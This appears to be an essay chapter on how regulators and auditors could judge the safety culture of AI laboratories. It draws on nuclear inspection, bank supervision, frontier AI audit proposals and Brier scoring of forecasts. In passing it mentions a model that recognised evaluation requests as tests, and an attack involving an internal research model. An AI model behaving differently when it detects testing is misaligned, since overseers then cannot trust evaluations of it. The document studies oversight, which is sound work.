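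The agency's staff take this as a sign that companies correct their own problems, but luck could produce much the same pattern. Suppose that a plant has 12 labelled findings a year, about the average in 2010, and that inspectors attach one label to 15 per cent of findings at every plant. By chance, four or more of the 12 will carry that label about 9 per cent of the time, and such a theme will usually vanish the next year. Six or more will carry it only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the new threshold of six produces fewer false alarms than the old threshold of four. But if a plant really has a problem and the label fits 30 per cent of its findings, the old threshold would detect it about 51 per cent of the time and the new one about 12 per cent. An AI regulator who counted a few dozen anomalies a year would face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed problems.

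Choosing a label is also partly subjective, because several often fit the same fault. NRC staff proposed replacing the 23 labels with three broad ones, and the Commission agreed in January 2026 (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). With fewer labels, inspectors will probably agree more often. But managers who are told their plant has a problem with "human performance" will know much less about what to fix than managers who are told their staff rush decisions.

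Some evidence suggests that the labels are informative. Plants that reached the threshold for a theme were at least twice as likely as others to fall out of Column 1 within a year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have led to a serious accident. The first result is partly circular, since inspectors' findings determine both the themes and the columns. The second is better evidence because a separate program identifies those events.

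Staff can provide evidence that is independent of inspectors. In 2010 an industry body surveyed staff at almost every American nuclear plant, asking them to rate statements such as "Personnel promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety". *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared 2,876 answers from 63 sites with the sites' records. Sites with higher scores for a questioning attitude did significantly better on eight of eleven measures in the same year and on six of eleven in the next. For example, they had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns, and fewer of their staff took complaints to the NRC.

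Chance alone would produce about one significant result in the 22. The same-year results are hard to interpret, because staff at a plant that has just had an emergency shutdown may think worse of their colleagues. The next year's results are better evidence, but they are mixed. The link with the number of labelled findings fell from a correlation of −0.47 to −0.19, which chance could explain. Even the links that lasted were modest. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation between sites, so a regulator could use it to choose which plant to visit first but not to predict which one will have an accident. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the industry's own institute, so all of them had some interest in finding that safety culture matters.

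In 2004 the Commission told its staff not to use surveys of plant employees, and to rely on inspectors' observations and other objective evidence. Morrow and colleagues' results suggest that the Commission gave up some useful information by doing so. But employees might have answered differently if the regulator had been reading their answers.

### Boardrooms and courtrooms

De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, began supervising behaviour and culture after the 2008 financial crisis, because it had learned too little from banks' capital and profits about how their directors made decisions. It hired organizational psychologists to work alongside its usual supervisors. Its 2015 book, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, describes how they study documents, survey and interview staff, and sit in on board meetings. At these meetings, a supervisor can see whether anybody contradicts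 a dominant chief executive, and whether the others take up the point or change the subject. Afterwards she tells the directors what she saw and discusses what they should change.

Sitting in on bank board meetings is probably the closest any regulator has come to observing an epistemic vice directly. But directors know they are being observed and can behave better than usual while the supervisor is there. A supervisor in the boardroom would also have missed the faulty formula in JPMorgan's spreadsheet, though she might have noticed that nobody asked why the estimate of risk had suddenly halved. The evidence for the method comes largely from supervisors' own accounts of the banks they assessed. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those banks would have corrected themselves anyway.

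Australian law gives culture a different role, as a way to prove a company's criminal fault. To convict a company of many federal crimes, a prosecutor must show that it acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, which is hard when no single manager knew everything. Section 12.3 of the Criminal Code lets the prosecutor do this by showing that a "corporate culture" within the company encouraged, tolerated or led to the crime, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Corporate culture covers attitudes, policies, rules and practices, either throughout the company or in the part where the crime happened. One kind of evidence is whether the employee who committed the crime reasonably expected a senior manager to permit it.

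The definition would cover Cedar's unwritten rule against opening the grading script. But the provision only helps to prove the state of mind behind a crime, and failing to read a transcript is not itself a crime. Prosecutors have also rarely used the provision since it took effect for federal crimes in 2001, perhaps because culture is too hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt or because other laws are easier to use. Court cases therefore offer little evidence about whether it changes how companies behave.

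Mistakes have different consequences under each approach. A Dutch supervisor who misreads a board wastes some of its time, an NRC inspector who picks the wrong label causes an argument, and a court that misreads a company's culture may convict an innocent company. Officials seem to rely on judgments of culture more readily when the result is a conversation or a closer look than when it is a punishment, and that seems appropriate.

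### Risk culture on paper

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". Under the Code, signs of such a culture include that leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, and pay does not reward reckless risk-taking. Other signs are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, people use internal reporting channels, and the company does not retaliate against those who take information to the authorities.

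A signatory that lacked most of these would need to explain why, but the Code does not require any particular one, because they are only examples. They also focus on whether staff can raise concerns, and barely cover whether anyone is looking for problems. At Cedar, a survey might find that everyone is comfortable raising concerns, even though nobody has any because nobody reads the transcripts.

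Outsiders have so far had to judge most companies by their documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

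Companies scored lowest in areas that bear on how they investigate their models. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without publishing a reason. A developer may have good reasons for doing so, but a careful one would publish them, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or is backsliding.

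Stelling and colleagues cover risk culture, but documents are particularly poor evidence of it. They acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that they checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality. A company could therefore raise its score with a well-written paragraph about candour while its engineers carried on as before, and a company with excellent habits could score low because nobody had thought to describe them. The ratings are very little evidence of a company's character, but they are good evidence of what it has committed to do, which matters in California, where a company can be fined for breaking its own framework.

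### Auditors with access

To learn more, an assessor needs access inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors check the safety claims of leading AI companies, using confidential material such as training records, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. Auditors would examine the company as a whole, including models that it uses only internally. This would have covered the research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, a model that fell outside the European rules.

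They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which is about the best that audits achieve today, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. The researchers want the most advanced companies to reach this level soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the two highest levels.

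Software could monitor a model's behaviour continuously, a serious incident or new release would trigger a review, and auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture in depth. This schedule suits an assessment of character quite well, since a habit that took years to form won't disappear in a week. But a new chief executive or a round of dismissals can change a company's habits fairly fast, so events like these should also trigger a review.

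The proposal is a design that nobody has tested as a whole. Some of its contributors work for organizations that assess AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, though the lead author warns that being listed doesn't mean agreeing with everything in the paper. The researchers recognize that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and recommend that a separate body audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. An auditor who only checked that a laboratory had an anomaly log would pass Cedar, so she would also have to open the log, pick some entries and ask what happened.

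In September 2026, leading companies offered something similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose first proposal was that companies embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). In early October the pledges were less than four weeks old, so it was too early to expect results. OpenAI says it still intends to bring evaluators in, but it has since dismissed the researcher who was METR's main technical contact there.

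Nuclear plants have long had embedded inspectors. NRC staff say that every power reactor site will keep at least two resident inspectors, regardless of other changes. A plant must admit these inspectors and pay for their hours, and it can't choose them. The AI companies' pledges are voluntary, so a company could later narrow its evaluators' access or quietly let the arrangement lapse.

How well embedded evaluators can audit a developer will therefore depend largely on their agreement with it. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI, for example, excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators with similar terms would learn a lot about a company's models but little about how it investigates them. To judge the company, they would need to see its closed queries and attend release meetings. They would also need the right to publish a disagreement, and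 a contract that the company can't end because it dislikes their report.

### Five indicators

An evaluator with that much access would still need to know what to look for. Each of the five indicators below concerns something a laboratory can record during its normal work.

| Indicator | What the assessor records | How a careless laboratory could look good |
|---|---|---|
| Time from anomaly to resolution | Days until a second person can confirm the explanation; share still unexplained after 30 days | Close everything as "grader error" on the first day |
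| Evaluations begun without a rule requiring them | Their share of all evaluations, and what prompted each one | Run many trivial tests |
| Recorded dissent and its fate | Objections, replies, effects on releases, and the objector's job a year later | Collect small objections and grant them |
| Published negative results | Share of unfavourable results published, compared with the favourable share | Publish only minor failures |
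| Forecasts registered before tests | Dated probabilities, scored against what happened | Forecast only easy questions |

Speed alone is a poor measure of how well a laboratory handles anomalies, because Cedar would score well on it by closing its queries in minutes. The time to resolve an anomaly should run until someone other than the person who closed the query has checked the explanation. The measure should also include anomalies that are still open. Suppose a laboratory resolves 30 of its 40 anomalies in two days each and never explains the other ten. If it reports only the average time for resolved cases, it will look quick. Also reporting that 25 per cent remain unexplained after a month would give a less flattering but more accurate picture.

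Voluntary evaluations are evidence of curiosity. Fir's engineer ran one when she rewrote 212 requests that the model had recognised as tests. But the share of a laboratory's evaluations that are voluntary can fall even when its staff are as curious as before. If 20 of its 80 evaluations are voluntary and legislators then make ten of those 20 compulsory, the share falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent. An assessor should therefore credit a laboratory for tests that it ran before anyone required them.

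Objections are informative even when managers overrule them. If a laboratory has no recorded objections over five releases, either its staff agree unusually often or it has taught them to keep quiet. If managers overruled 20 objections and the predicted fault later appeared in eight of those cases, the assessor should ask what the managers knew and whether they have since given such objections more weight. OpenAI promised in 2025 to let testers' impressions block a launch, so its record of handling objections would be particularly interesting.

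To check whether a laboratory underreports negative results, the assessor needs a list of every evaluation it started. Suppose it ran 50 and published 28 of the 30 good results (93 per cent) but only five of the 20 bad ones (25 per cent). It may have sound reasons to withhold some of the rest, for example if a result would teach criminals a technique. The assessor can read those results in confidence and judge whether the reasons are sound.

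### Scoring a team's forecasts

Forecasts are the easiest of the five to score. Before a test, a team writes down how likely it thinks each result is. Afterwards an assessor can calculate the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose a team prepares ten tests, each for a different hazard, and before each one forecasts a 95 per cent chance that the hazard is absent. The hazard is absent in seven tests and present in three. If the penalty for each forecast is its squared error, the penalty is (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 for each correct forecast and 0.95² = 0.9025 for each wrong one. The average is (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) ÷ 10, or about 0.27. Always forecasting 50 per cent, which expresses no view either way, would have given a lower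 average penalty of 0.25. Always forecasting 70 per cent would have given (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each of the ten hazards had an independent 5 per cent chance of appearing, three or more would appear only about one time in 90.

The team that said 70 per cent was well calibrated, meaning that its stated probability matched how often the event happened, but its forecasts didn't show which three models or features to worry about. A better team might have said 90 per cent for the seven harmless cases and 40 per cent for the three dangerous ones. It would have scored (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.16) ÷ 10 = 0.055. The Brier score therefore rewards distinguishing between cases as well as being well calibrated.

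It is also difficult for a team to cheat by shading its answers. Suppose a team believes that a hazard has a probability *p* of being absent but reports *q*. Its expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². The slope with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the team expects its best score when it reports what it believes. An insouciant team can't get round this as easily as it could a target for forecast ranges. Unless it knows something about how often hazards appear, the best score it can be sure of is 0.25, by always saying 50 per cent.

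A team can still cheat by choosing its own questions. If it forecasts 100 hazards that almost never occur, gives each a 99 per cent chance of being absent, and one turns out to be present, it will score about 0.01, which looks excellent. An assessor should set the questions herself or compare the team's score with the score from quoting the base rate. The score also weights every error alike, so missing a lethal dose counts no more than missing a rude reply.

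The team may also control the outcome. If it forecasts that a hazard is absent, it can protect its score by running a weak test that is unlikely to find the hazard. Someone else should run the test, preferably someone who doesn't know what the team predicted.

### Gaming, capture and silence

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people have to meet it as a target, and every indicator in the table is vulnerable to this. An assessor can make gaming riskier by having a random sample of closed anomalies reinvestigated. If 30 per cent of a laboratory's closed anomalies have false explanations and she samples ten, she will find at least one false explanation about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If only 5 per cent are false, she will find one about 40 per cent of the time, but such a laboratory is also less of a worry.

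Using several indicators together helps, because gaming one tends to worsen another. A laboratory that closes every anomaly on the first day will have little to show for its voluntary evaluations, since many of those begin with an anomaly that someone left open. It helps even more if the indicators only decide where an assessor looks next, because managers will work less hard to avoid a visit than a fine. The drawback is that a laboratory with bad habits may have little reason to change them until the visits find something.

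Inspectors can also come to see things as the company does, because they work in its offices, use its jargon and may hope to be hired there. Brundage and colleagues suggest compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts, so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor. They also want alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. These rules address financial ties better than friendly ones. METR admitted that its wish to stay on good terms with developers had influenced how it wrote up the Hugging Face investigation, although no salary was involved. Rotating evaluators between companies would weaken such ties, but each newcomer would need months to learn how a laboratory works.

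An inspecting agency may also have the vices it looks for. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) praises the NRC for intervening when plants discourage staff from raising problems, but argues that surveys of the agency's own employees showed too many of them feared reprisals. The group campaigns on nuclear safety and often criticizes the NRC, but it was citing the employees' own answers. An agency with this problem can still spot it elsewhere, but its inspectors may hesitate to report findings that their managers will dislike.

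Politicians can weaken an inspectorate too. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes changes, including a vote in March 2026, that together cut routine reactor inspection hours by 38 per cent. The agency cites better plant performance, advances in technology, and a law and an executive order directing it to be more efficient. The cut may be a reasonable response to 25 years of improvement, but inspectors will spend less time at plants that seem to be doing well, where the 2023 review found the NRC's oversight of culture was weakest.

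The hardest of these problems is that the prospect of outside readers can discourage staff from writing down what they notice. If an engineer knows that an inspector, a plaintiff's lawyer or a journalist may read her note about a strange transcript, she may tell a colleague about the transcript instead of writing the note. The laboratory then records fewer anomalies, so it looks better to the assessor but knows less about its models. When several states demanded that OpenAI preserve its documents after the Hugging Face attack, the company's lawyers might well have advised staff to be careful about what they wrote.

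Protecting people who write things down seems to help. The NRC tells plant staff that it will avoid attributing their comments to them as far as possible. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and they file many reports. A laboratory could promise not to punish anyone for an anomaly they logged, and a regulator could treat a logged anomaly more leniently than one that came to light some other way.

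Legislators could help by adopting a testing rule that requires every developer to keep a dated log of anomalies for five years. An inspector could check compliance without judging the developer's character. Developers could still make dishonest entries, but they would have trouble explaining an empty log.

Assessors can also compare the reports staff write with the logs that evaluation software automatically keeps of every run. Suppose a laboratory's staff wrote 50 anomaly reports for 1,000 runs in the spring and 20 for 2,000 runs in the autumn, so the rate fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The new models may behave much better, or the staff may have become less likely to report anomalies. To find out, the assessor can read 100 randomly chosen autumn runs and count the anomalies that nobody reported.
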